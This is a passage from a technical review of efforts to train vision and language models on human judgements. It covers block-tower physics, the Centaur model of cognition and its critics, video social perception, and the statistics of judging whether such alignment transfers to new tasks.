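| Segmentation | Tuning on NIGHTS | Base model | 16 of 20 | Overlap up 1.8 points for DINO, down 1.3 for DINOv2 |
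| Depth estimation | Tuning on NIGHTS | Base model | 27 of 36 | Error down 0.2–2.3% for DINO; from 2% lower to 7.5% higher for DINOv2 |
| Natural image classification | Tuning on NIGHTS | Base model | 7 of 42 | Down 1.9 points on average |
| One-shot classification | AligNet | Base model | 32 of 40 | Varies widely; at best 2.7 times the base accuracy |
| BREEDS | AligNet | Base model | All networks in the main comparison, on all four tests; SigLIP2 on most | Largest for weak base models |
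| ImageNet-A | AligNet | Base model | All networks in the main comparison | Up 5.6 points on average, 9.5 at most |
| CIFAR-100 with few examples | gLocal with Tip-Adapter | Tip-Adapter alone | All reported CLIP networks | Up 6.3–18.7% |
| Predicting brain activity | Tuning on brain recordings | Base model | 5 of 6 training datasets | Moderate, growing with the number of recordings |

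## Predicting people in unfamiliar experiments after training on their answers

In the learning tasks, a separate, simple model turned a network's vectors into predicted choices. Language models and models that handle both images and text can answer an experiment's questions themselves, so researchers can fine-tune them directly on participants' answers. Fine-tuning usually makes these models better at predicting new participants' answers in an experiment they were trained on. It is less clear how much a new experiment can differ from those in training before the benefit disappears.

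### Judging block towers

In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2-VL, an open model for images and text, to judge whether a tower of blocks would fall. The results below are for the version with 7 billion parameters, which before this training was no more accurate than guessing.

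The training pictures showed 10,000 computer-generated towers of two to four coloured blocks. About 100 people judged roughly 100 towers each, so every picture had one human answer. Only 63.5% of these answers were correct. As in AligNet's distillation control, the researchers trained another copy of the model in the same way, but on the correct answers instead of the human ones.

They then compared the models with people on three new sets of pictures. A hundred people judged 120 generated towers, and 107 people judged photographs of 100 real towers. Another hundred people saw 80 generated pyramids and answered a different question, which was whether any other blocks would fall if the red one were not there.

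With only two possible answers, a model and a person will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1 - p_i)(1 - p_j)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which the two give the same answer, $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their accuracies, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance. This is the same measure as the error consistency in Li and colleagues' study of distorted photographs. As an invented example, suppose a person and a model judge 100 towers:

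| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Model wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They give the same answer on 70 towers, the 50 that both get right and the 20 that both get wrong. Chance would produce agreement of $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$, so kappa is $(0.70 - 0.54) / (1 - 0.54) = 0.35$. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues calculated kappa between the model and each person, then averaged the values.

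| Training data | Generated towers | Photographs of real towers | Pyramids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements of towers | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Correct answers about towers | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Correct answers about pyramids | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.42 |

Training on human judgements instead of correct answers added 0.18 on generated towers and 0.21 on photographs. The advantage therefore carried over fully to towers that looked different, but not at all to the pyramids.

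The failure on pyramids is surprising because the two questions are closely related. Removing the red block from a three-block pyramid leaves a two-block tower, and the model had learned to judge such towers. The model could also learn both tasks, since it was accurate on both after training on a mixture of towers and pyramids. A model trained on pyramids can also agree with people about them, as the 0.42 in the last row shows.

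The success on photographs may partly reflect a bias that the model shares with people. This version of kappa corrects for accuracy, but not for a preference for one answer. Suppose half of the towers are stable, a model always answers "fall", and a person answers "fall" 60% of the time. The model's accuracy is 50%, so the expected agreement is 50%, but the actual agreement is 60%. Kappa is 0.20, even though the model's answer doesn't depend on the picture. If people tend to expect towers to fall, a model could learn this tendency from their answers and apply it to any tower. Comparing how often people and the model answered "fall" would help check this.

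### Centaur

A model trained on one question is unlikely to learn anything general about people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used much more varied data. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments, mainly on learning, decision-making and memory. They transcribed each participant's whole session into text, then created a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on the transcripts.

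The loss counted only the participants' answers, so Centaur learned to predict what a person would do next given the instructions and everything the person had seen and done so far. Training used low-rank additions with 0.15% as many parameters as Llama and made one pass through the data. Longer training led to overfitting.

Binz and colleagues kept back 10% of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were missing from Psych-101 and differed from it in various ways:

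- **A new cover story.** In the two-step task, participants make two choices in a row in search of treasure. They travelled by spaceship in the training data and by magic carpet in the test.
- **A changed structure.** In Maggie's farm, participants repeatedly choose between three options with uncertain rewards. Psych-101 has similar games with two options or with more than three, but none with exactly three.
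- **A new domain.** Participants answered logical reasoning questions based on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The researchers had deliberately left logical reasoning out of Psych-101.

The table gives the negative log likelihood per answer, so lower is better. Guessing between two options would score 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
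| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Changed structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

For new participants, Centaur gave the person's actual answer a typical probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. The comparison with the specialised models is less fair outside the training experiments, because those models took their parameters from the most similar experiment in Psych-101. For Maggie's farm, that was a game with only two options.

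The result for logical reasoning is weaker than it looks. A score of 1.65 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of 19% to the answer a participant chose. LSAT questions normally have five options, so if the data contain only answers to such questions, uniform guessing would give each answer 20% and do slightly better than Centaur. Centaur's advantage over Llama could then come mostly from being less confident when it was wrong.

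This could affect the other comparisons too. Suppose 70% of people choose an option and a model gives it a probability of 95%. The model's average score is 0.93. Lowering the probability to 70% improves the score to 0.61, although the model still favours the same option. That 0.32 improvement is larger than any of Centaur's margins over Llama in the table. Demircan and colleagues removed this kind of advantage by fitting a slope to each participant's choices for every network they tested. Binz and colleagues made no such adjustment to Llama, so Centaur's margin may come partly from having learned how noisy people's choices are. Fitting a single confidence setting for Llama on the training participants would show how much.

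Results in the preprint *Centaur* (2024) suggest that Llama's confidence was a problem. On the THINGS odd-one-out task, Llama scored 1.14 (lower is better), slightly worse than guessing among three options (1.10). Centaur scored 0.81, much better than guessing, so Llama's confidence can't explain all of Centaur's advantage on this task.

### Centaur on the image-based learning tasks

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on six more kinds of experiment from outside Psych-101. Two were the category and reward learning tasks of Demircan and colleagues, with the same recorded choices. Centaur predicted both sets of choices significantly better than Llama did. It also did significantly better on moral decisions, economic games and everyday behaviour, but not on a task that required long sequences of decisions.

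Centaur predicted choices in both learning tasks better than its own base model, which is a matched baseline. This suggests that it succeeded where Harmonization, DreamSim and gLocal had not, but the test differs from the original one in two important ways.

Centaur works only with text, so words had to replace the photographs. Its prompts also normally include the participant's earlier choices, whereas the learner that Demircan and colleagues fitted to each network's vectors was given only the correct answers. If a participant keeps sending gifts to Julty by mistake, Centaur can use this to predict the next choice, but the learner can't. Centaur's advantage therefore doesn't show that it represents the objects in a more human way.

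The tasks were also less new to Centaur than they seem. Its training data, Psych-101, includes THINGS odd-one-out answers, so the hidden rules overlapped with that data, as they did with gLocal's. This overlap illustrates why, as *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues, judging a fine-tuned model requires a careful look at its training data.

Binz and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning on other data would also have helped by testing three versions of Llama that other developers had tuned for instruction following, reasoning and other purposes. None predicted people better than the base model, so the content of the training data matters. But those versions had not learned the format of the transcripts. A stricter control would be to train Llama on the same transcripts, with people's choices replaced by those of a simple cognitive model.

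Transfer also depends on model size. Minitaur, built in the same way from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, predicted people well in experiments close to its training data but generalised less robustly. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) applies the same method to models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, which should make it easier to study how size affects transfer.

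### Does Centaur need to know the task?

Critics suspect that Centaur relies on habits that appear in any list of human choices, such as repeating the last answer or switching between answers in a regular way. If someone repeats the previous choice 80% of the time, a model that predicts from this habit alone scores 0.50 on a task with two options, which is about as good as Centaur's score on the magic carpet task.

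In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu separated the task information from the history of choices. Centaur still outperformed specialised cognitive models when its prompt described no psychological task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when the history was missing. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from dependencies between successive choices.

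*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports further tests by researchers at Zhejiang University, who used the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. They changed the prompts in three ways:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Instructions removed | Better than the cognitive models on all four tasks, and better than Llama on two |
| Everything removed except the choices | Better than the cognitive models on two of the four tasks |
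| Instructions replaced by an order always to answer "J" | Better than the cognitive models on all four tasks, and better than Llama on two |

The researchers conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But Centaur did significantly better with the original prompts than with any of the altered ones, so it must have used some information about the task.

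The test with the misleading instruction is the least convincing of these. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the transcript still showed the participant pressing other keys. A sensible observer would conclude that the participant was ignoring the instruction and would predict that they would keep doing so. Only Centaur's predictions of the first few choices, before the transcript shows what the participant is doing, could show whether it takes the instructions into account.

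The other tests are harder to dismiss. A model can legitimately use someone's earlier choices, because people have habits and a good model of behaviour should include them. But if those habits are similar in most experiments, a model can predict people in a new experiment without having learned anything about how they approach that problem. Success in an unfamiliar experiment is then much weaker evidence of a general model of human thinking.

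An analysis by Binz and colleagues partly answers this criticism and partly supports it. They estimated noise ceilings for two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later. Centaur exceeded both ceilings, which is possible because the estimates ignore patterns across a person's choices. When it had to predict each choice without seeing the person's earlier ones, it reached only about half of the ceiling. It still matched the specialised cognitive models, so in these two experiments it had learned about the task itself as well as about habits, but its advantage over those models came from seeing the earlier choices.

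They also report a test in which participants predicted moves in economic games, some made by people and others by an artificial player with matched statistics. Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human moves and 35% of the artificial ones, much like the participants in the original study. General habits alone would not easily explain this difference.

Predicting a real person's next choice is also easier than imitating a whole session, because errors can build up when the model continues from its own answers. Binz and colleagues simulated whole sessions in three experiments, and Centaur behaved much like people. But *Science* (2025) reported that sceptics had found that it recalled far more digits than people do and responded with superhuman reaction times. Anyone using Centaur in place of participants should therefore check it against real people in each new kind of experiment. Another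 critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, still describes Psych-101 as a valuable resource for training and testing models of human behaviour.

### Adding reasons to odd-one-out answers

Whereas Centaur learned what people chose, E and colleagues also tried to teach models why they chose it, using 80,000 THINGS triplets and the 66-dimension embedding. For each triplet, they removed one dimension at a time and found the one whose removal most changed the probability of the human choice. A language model then wrote an explanation based on that dimension. They trained Qwen3-VL models to produce the explanation before the answer.

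The table gives agreement with people on 453,642 new triplets, for which E and colleagues use a noise ceiling of 68.7%. It also gives scores on MMMU and MMBench, two general tests of models that handle images and text.

| Model size | Untuned, immediate answer | Untuned, step by step | Aligned | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% | 48.4 → 51.6 | 83.0 → 81.4 |
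| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% | 50.7 → 54.2 | 83.9 → 83.9 |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% | 53.2 → 57.6 | 87.4 → 83.9 |

Asking the untuned models to reason step by step raised their agreement by 12 to 18 points. Training added another 1 to 5 points, with the smallest gain in the largest model. Comparing the trained models with untuned models that answered immediately would make the training look several times more effective than it was.

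The explanations seem to have helped, although many were poor. Training the older Qwen2.5-VL with them raised its agreement from 56.6% to 59.3%, while training it on the choices alone left it at 56.2%. Another model, used as a judge, rated only about 70% of the explanations logically valid. In one published example, the odd one out is the corset, but the explanation is that only the bacon is food.

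It is hard to tell whether the human judgements caused the changes on the general tests, because the aligned models also trained on about 229,000 other examples. These included captions, documents and comparisons between pictures, which the untuned models had not received in this form. The other examples could have caused the gains on MMMU, the losses on MMBench, or both. About 10,700 of them came from DreamSim's data on human similarity judgements. A better baseline would be a model trained on the other examples without any human similarity judgements.

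### Social scenes in video

In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) used the odd-one-out task with three-second videos of two people interacting. They collected 49,484 judgements of 250 clips from 245 participants. None of the training judgements involved the 50 test clips, so this is a stricter test than one that uses new triplets of familiar objects.

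They fine-tuned several networks with low-rank additions, using a loss with two parts. The first is a hinge loss on the odd-one-out answers, as in DreamSim. The second is based on representational similarity analysis and rewards a high correlation between the network's distances and people's.

The score is the squared rank correlation between the network's similarities and people's on the test clips, with a noise ceiling of 0.213. V-JEPA 2.1, a network that learned from video without labels, rose from 0.058 to 0.165. Garcia and Isik also trained a control on similarities that a language model computed between written captions of the clips, and it reached 0.123.

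The control reproduced about 60% of the improvement on this measure, although they conclude that it fails to reproduce the gains. The remaining 0.042 is better evidence for the value of the similarity judgements than the full improvement is. The control also depended on people, because participants had written the captions.

The result here also depends on the measure. For CLIP, the squared correlation rose from 0.127 to 0.156, but agreement on individual test triplets fell from 69.4% to 67.8%. VideoMAE, another video network, showed the same pattern. With only 368 test triplets, falls of this size could easily be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that agreement on individual triplets improved.

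Garcia and Isik then tested transfer to a more distant task, using animations in which simple shapes chase, help or hinder each other. They froze V-JEPA 2.1 and trained a linear probe on 400 animations to label the interactions as friendly, neutral or adversarial. On 100 other animations, accuracy rose from 55% with the base model to 81% with the aligned one, close to the average agreement between people (about 83%).

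They call this zero-shot transfer, although the probe had 400 labelled examples. But the network itself had not trained on the animations, so training on human judgements of real people seems to have made relevant information easier for the probe to find. The comparison was with the base model, so it doesn't show whether training on captions would have helped as much. The alignment also did little harm on a standard test of recognising actions, where V-JEPA 2.1 gained about two points and TimeSformer, another aligned network, barely changed.

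### The effect of distance

The table lists the main results roughly from the smallest change between training and test to the largest. The scores are on different scales, so the two numbers in each row can be compared only with each other.

| Difference from the training data | Model | Comparison model | Trained on human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| New triplets of familiar objects | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 52.3% agreement (step by step) | 57.0% |
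| New people in familiar experiments | Centaur | 0.58 error (untuned) | 0.44 |
| New clips of people | V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.123 squared correlation (trained on captions) | 0.165 |
| Photographs instead of generated towers | Qwen2-VL | 0.10 kappa (trained on correct answers) | 0.31 |
| New cover story | Centaur | 0.63 error (untuned) | 0.51 |
| Three options instead of two or many | Centaur | 0.62 error (untuned) | 0.42 |
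| Moving shapes and a new question | V-JEPA 2.1 | 55% accuracy (untuned) | 81% |
| Pyramids and a new question | Qwen2-VL | 0.01 kappa (trained on correct answers) | −0.01 |
| Logical reasoning | Centaur | 1.92 error (untuned) | 1.65 |

Training on people's answers usually still helped when the people, pictures or story changed, but results were mixed when the question changed. V-JEPA 2.1 performed well on a new question, but it was given 400 labelled examples, and both of its tasks concerned social interaction. The tower model was given no examples of the pyramid question and did not improve on it.

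Centaur's margin over Llama didn't shrink as the experiments became less familiar. It was 0.14 for new people, 0.12 for the new cover story, 0.20 for the changed structure and 0.27 for logical reasoning. The margin would probably have shrunk if Centaur had mainly learned how people solve particular problems. This result fits better with the idea that much of what it learned applies to nearly any experiment, such as how often people repeat themselves and how noisy their choices are. But there were only four tests, and they had different numbers of options, so they can't settle this.

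The variety of the training data probably matters too. Qwen2-VL models trained on both towers and pyramids agreed with people more on towers, including the photographs, than models trained on towers alone. Centaur was trained on 160 experiments, but it also had far more training data and was ten times as large. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers could train the same model on the same number of choices from 5, 20 or 160 experiments and compare how well each version predicts people's choices in new experiments.

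## Deciding what a failure to transfer shows

An aligned network that predicts people no better than its baseline may have gained nothing from the human data, or it may have gained something that the experiment was too small, or its learner too insensitive, to detect. Before explaining a failure, it is worth checking whether the comparison could have detected a gain, because a few networks can easily produce a run of wins or losses by chance.

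### Counting wins

A sign test treats each pair of networks like a coin toss. If alignment makes no difference, the aligned network has an even chance of beating its baseline, so it wins five pairs out of five with probability $(1/2)^5$, or 1 in 32. Five losses are equally likely, and the two-sided p-value counts both outcomes, giving $2/32 = 0.0625$. Even five wins out of five therefore miss the usual threshold of 0.05. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, lists five out of five as significant, apparently because its table uses an approximation that puts the threshold at 4.7 wins.

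Demircan and colleagues had only three pairs for DreamSim, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.25 and no result could have been significant. With seven pairs, as for Harmonization and gLocal, the p-value is 0.016 if the method wins all seven but 0.125 if it wins only six. A method that really improves 80% of all networks would win all seven pairs only 21% of the time, so the test would fail to detect it about four times in five.

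gLocal won three pairs out of seven in each task, which is as close to even as seven pairs allow. The overall record for the three methods, 12 wins in 34 comparisons, would have a p-value of 0.12 even if the comparisons were independent.

The sign test ignores the size of each win. Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which ranks the differences from smallest to largest, regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks of the gains and losses separately. For gLocal in category learning, the three gains have ranks 2, 3 and 7, which add up to 12, and the ranks of the four losses add up to 16. With seven pairs, the smaller total would have to be 2 or less to reach the 0.05 level, so this test doesn't show a pattern either.

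The same caution applies to successes. AligNet won 32 of 40 comparisons in one-shot classification, but these comparisons aren't independent, because they come from four networks, each tested on the same ten datasets. A change that helps a network recognise birds from one photograph will often help it recognise flowers too, so ten wins by one network are weaker evidence than one win by each of ten networks. Treating the comparisons as 40 independent coin tosses gives a p-value of about 0.0002, which therefore overstates the evidence.

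A standard formula for clustered data gives a rough idea of how much less. If two results from the same network have a correlation of $\rho$, then 40 results in groups of ten are worth about

$$\frac{40}{1 + (10 - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.3, that is 11. A similar share of wins, nine out of 11, has a p-value of 0.065. With a correlation of 1, only four independent results remain, and even four wins out of four would give 0.125.

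Muttenthaler and colleagues report the improvement as significant at the 0.05 level, and they may well be right that these four networks would also improve on most new datasets. But four networks are a small sample for judging whether others would improve. All four learned from the same teacher, so comparing them can't show how much the improvement depends on that teacher.

### No consistent gain, no average gain and no effect

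Demircan and colleagues looked for a consistent gain, meaning one that holds across most models and tasks. A method can fail this test despite a positive average gain, if a few networks improve a lot. It can also pass with a negligible average gain, if most networks improve slightly. Demšar imagines an algorithm that beats another on all of a thousand datasets, never by a significant margin, and points out that chance could hardly explain this.

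gLocal shows how fragile an average can be. Its seven changes in R² in category learning run from −0.027 to +0.053 and average +0.001. Without DINOv2 ViT-L, the network that gained most, the average would be −0.008.

An average near zero is also weak evidence that a method has no effect. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) compares heart rates in two small groups and gets a p-value of 0.28. The data are compatible with a difference large enough to matter, though many authors would report that the groups did not differ.

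To support a claim of no meaningful effect, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose the smallest effect that would matter, then try to reject both a positive effect and a negative effect of at least that size. If they can reject both at the 0.05 level, the true effect is probably too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and positive values of the chosen effect.

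Here are the intervals for gLocal, calculated from the changes in R² of its seven networks.

| Task | Average change in R² | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Category learning | +0.001 | −0.019 to +0.021 |
| Reward learning | −0.010 | −0.036 to +0.015 |

A reasonable bound might be 0.01, since training on captions raised R² by an average of 0.014 over training on images alone in the SLIP comparison. Both intervals include zero, and neither fits between −0.01 and +0.01. The data therefore don't show an average effect, but they don't rule out a meaningful one either. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that researchers should specify the bounds in advance, so this calculation, with a bound chosen afterwards, is only an illustration. It also assumes that the changes are roughly normally distributed, and seven networks are too few to check this.

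If gLocal's true average effect were zero and other networks varied as much as these seven, an equivalence test would need roughly 60 to 100 networks to have an 80% chance of showing that the average effect lies within ±0.01. For ±0.02, it would need about 17 to 27.

Even a successful equivalence test would apply only to the average across networks. gLocal could double one network's score and halve another's, and the two changes would cancel out. To test whether gLocal helped DINOv2 ViT-L, researchers should use participants as the sample instead of networks. For each of the 91 people in the category learning task, they can compare how well the network predicted that person's choices with and without gLocal. A clear average gain would suggest that gLocal would also help DINOv2 ViT-L predict new participants' choices, but it would be little evidence about other networks.

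### The wrong kind of similarity, or damaged features

Two of DreamSim's three networks lost 40% or more of their scores in each task, and losses that large are worth explaining despite the small sample. One explanation is that NIGHTS, which focuses on pose, layout and colour, captures the wrong kind of similarity for these rules. Another is that fine-tuning damaged features of the base model that the learner needed.

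Both explanations predict that DreamSim will do badly with a rule about food, so the existing results can't distinguish them. A rule about viewpoint could, such as one where Julty likes objects photographed from the side and Folty likes those photographed from the front. If NIGHTS teaches a different kind of similarity, DreamSim should beat its baseline on this rule and still lose on food. If tuning does more general damage, DreamSim should lose on both. Tuning on NIGHTS improved counting and worsened natural image classification, which favours the first explanation, though neither test involved predicting people's behaviour.

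Researchers should also be able to detect damage without participants. They could train a linear probe on thousands of labelled photographs to separate food from everything else. If the tuned network still did worse than its base model, the information would be missing or inaccessible to a linear probe, not just less prominent. They could also concatenate the base model's vector with the tuned one, which should restore the lost performance if damage was the cause. Because DreamSim's changes consist of added matrices, researchers could multiply those matrices by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 to see whether smaller changes do less damage.

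The two explanations are less distinct than they sound, because the same change to a network can hurt one task and help another. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the naive transform (the version of gLocal without its protections) cut the distance between an otter and a warthog from 0.305 to 0.006. This makes the two animals much harder to tell apart but does almost no harm when the task is to decide whether something is an animal. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the same transform badly hurt learning from five examples per category but raised the average score for anomaly detection, which means spotting images that don't belong to a given class, from 90.2 to 92.8.

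The finished version of gLocal has a milder trade-off. With five examples per category, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 49.3% to 59.2% on Entity-13, a test with broad categories, and lowered it from 48.0% to 44.8% on CIFAR-100, which has narrower categories.

A mismatch between data and rules is a much less plausible explanation for gLocal's uneven results in the learning tasks, because the rules came from the same kind of answers as its training data. But the match may have been closer for some rules than for others. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that gLocal's transform moved food, drink, plants and animals especially far from the other categories of THINGS objects. If the kind of similarity matters, gLocal should have helped more with the food and animal rules than with the metallic one. Splitting the existing results by rule would test this.

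### Too little room to improve

Alignment may add little to a network that already agrees with people. For example, DINO scored 62.9% on the fine-grained triplets in Levels both before and after AligNet, close to the 65.9% agreement among people.

The base models probably had room to improve on the learning tasks. The regression that Demircan and colleagues fitted to participants' answers implies that a typical person answered correctly about 76% of the time in category learning. Predictions based on only the rule and this error rate would achieve an R² of about 0.20. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 0.134 before gLocal was applied, and most of the other base models scored much lower.

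If a lack of room for improvement were the problem, networks with high starting scores should have gained least. For gLocal, the rank correlation between starting score and gain was −0.29 in category learning and −0.86 in reward learning. But a negative correlation is almost guaranteed, because the gain is the final score minus the starting score, and a network that scored well by luck at the start will tend to gain less. If the scores before and after were unrelated and varied equally, the correlation would still be about −0.7.

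Researchers can remove the part due to luck by measuring the starting score on half of the participants and the gain on the other half. Gains that then shrink towards zero as the starting score rises would support the explanation that the best networks have little room to improve. Large gains by those networks would count against it. A lack of room to improve would not explain losses, such as CLIP ViT-L/14's loss of about a third of its score in reward learning.

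### Similarity that depends on context

All the methods described so far give each photograph one fixed vector, but people's judgements of similarity can change with context. A horse-drawn cart resembles a dog in one respect and a canoe in another, so people may judge it closer to either one depending on what else is in view. No fixed set of vectors can express both judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that AligNet ignores context.

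Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built a model that takes context into account. It first applies a learned linear transformation to each vector and scales the result to length 1, which gives $\tilde x$. A fourth image, the context $c$, then determines a matrix $A_c$, and the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$s_{ij|c} = \tilde x_i^\top A_c\, \tilde x_j$$

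As an invented example, suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for "animal" and one for "vehicle". The dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1) and the cart is (0.71, 0.71). Without context, the cart's similarity to both the dog and the canoe is 0.71. If the context is a deer, $A_c$ might double the animal direction and halve the vehicle direction. The cart's similarity to the dog then rises to about 1.4 and its similarity to the canoe falls to about 0.35, so the canoe becomes the odd one out. People who saw the deer also picked the canoe.

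The human answers came from an older experiment in which people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each trial into six triplets, each containing the two chosen images and one of the six rejected ones, with the central image as context. The table gives the percentage of new triplets on which each model picked the rejected image.

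| Network | Original vectors | Fixed linear transformation | Context-sensitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT classifier | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT classifier with AligNet | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

(The differences in the paper's appendix don't quite match this table for some networks. For the original DINOv2, they imply about 67% for the context-sensitive model.)

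Context added 7 to 10 points over a fixed transformation, with or without AligNet. However, the way the triplets were made gives context a built-in advantage. People picked the two of three images that best matched a central image, without comparing the three with one another. The central image is the context, so a model could find the rejected image just by picking the one least similar to it. Born and colleagues mention that their conversion to triplets assumes that the two chosen images are similar to each other, but they don't compare their model with this simple strategy. Part of the gain may therefore come from access to the image people used as a reference, rather than from a change in how the model judges similarity.

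It is also unclear how much this matters for the learning tasks. The learner in those tasks already adapts, because feedback leads it to put more weight on whatever predicts the right dinosaur. Fixed vectors are much less of a limitation when the learner that uses them can stretch or ignore any direction. But the learner can't represent an effect of the pictures themselves, such as a participant judging a spoon differently because it appears beside a cake.

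Reward learning would be a good place to look for such effects, since every trial shows two pictures. If a model that lets each picture change the representation of the other predicts choices better than the same learner with fixed vectors, context is part of the problem. If it doesn't, the explanation is much weaker for these tasks. Another test would be to give people odd-one-out triplets before and after they learn the metallic rule. If their answers shifted towards metal, that would show that the task changes what they find similar, and that judgements collected in advance miss this.

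### A learner that hides the change

An alignment method might improve the vectors but barely change the predictions, because a learner fitted to the vectors can adjust its weights to compensate. For methods like gLocal, which only apply a linear transformation, we can calculate exactly how much a common type of learner compensates.

Ridge regression predicts a target $y$ from a vector $x$ with the weights $w$ that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights:

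$$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 + \lambda\, w^\top w$$

Now replace each $x$ with $Wx$, where $W$ is invertible, meaning that another matrix can undo it. The learner needs new weights $u$, and it minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - u^\top W x_i)^2 + \lambda\, u^\top u$$

Let $v = W^\top u$. The prediction $u^\top W x$ is then simply $v^\top x$, so $v$ contains the weights that the learner in effect applies to the original vector. Solving for $u$ gives $u = (W^\top)^{-1} v$, and substituting this into the penalty gives

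$$\sum_i (y_i - v^\top x_i)^2 + \lambda\, v^\top (W^\top W)^{-1} v$$

This is regression on the original vectors with a different penalty. The transformation therefore acts only as a prior belief about the likely rule. The same substitution works for the logistic regression in category learning, because its loss also depends on the weights only through the prediction. gLocal also adds a constant vector $b$, but this shifts every prediction by the same amount, which an unpenalised intercept in the learner can offset.

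*Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes the same equivalence in models of brain activity. Any two sets of features that span the same space predict equally well if the weights are not penalised, but with a penalty, changing the features amounts to changing the prior. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) treats ridge regression as one of a family of linear decoders that differ in the matrix used to penalise the weights.

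A prior matters less as data accumulate. With a single feature, a penalty of 1, and $n$ examples that all have $x = 1$ and a target of 1, the learner predicts $n/(n+1)$. If $W$ doubles the feature, the penalty on $v$ becomes $v^2/4$ and the prediction becomes $4n/(4n+1)$.

| Examples | Original feature | Doubled feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.976 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.998 |

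The two learners differ by 0.3 after one example and by less than 0.01 after 100. This fits the few-shot tests by Muttenthaler and colleagues, in which gLocal helped most when examples were scarce.

In the learning tasks, the learner can completely cancel the effect of a uniform change. Doubling every feature has the same effect as dividing the penalty by four. The example keeps the penalty at 1, but Demircan and colleagues tuned it for each participant in category learning, which would cancel the doubling.

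Tuning the penalty can't cancel a change in the relative size of features. Suppose the first photograph shows a metallic, grey kettle, represented by the vector (1, 1), and the target and the penalty are both 1. The original learner gives each feature a weight of 1/3. If $W$ doubles the metallic feature, the effective weights after this single example become 2/3 for metallic and 1/6 for grey. Changing the penalty changes both weights but keeps their ratio at four to one.

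The example with one feature also makes the prior seem to fade faster than it would in practice, because even all 120 photographs in category learning can't determine several hundred weights without the penalty. Relatedly, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) shows that any similarity measure that ignores invertible linear transformations gives the same result for every representation with at least as many dimensions as there are examples. The learner's predictions can differ between such representations only because of the penalty, so gLocal could affect its predictions up to the last trial.

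The learner may therefore be hiding a difference made by gLocal, but that would explain at most part of gLocal's results. If this explanation is right, any difference in choice prediction should be largest in the first trials and shrink afterwards, which researchers could check by plotting the scores trial by trial. They could also use a learner that relies on distances, such as one that assigns each photograph to the dinosaur with the most similar earlier gifts. If gLocal made no difference with such a learner, even in the first 20 trials, the explanation would be wrong.

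The derivation doesn't cover Harmonization, DreamSim or AligNet, because changing the weights inside a network need not have a linear effect on its final vectors. In Born and colleagues' results, AligNet gave SigLIP a lead of 10 points over the original network, but the lead fell to 1.3 points once both versions had a linear transformation fitted to about a million training trials. For the ViT classifier, the lead fell only from 19.3 to 12.5 points. A linear transformation could therefore reproduce most of what AligNet did for SigLIP on this task, but much less of what it did for the classifier.

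### A protocol for a decisive test

The public choices and code are enough for some of these checks, such as splitting the results by rule or by trial. To decide whether an alignment method transfers to learning tasks, researchers would need a new experiment along these lines:

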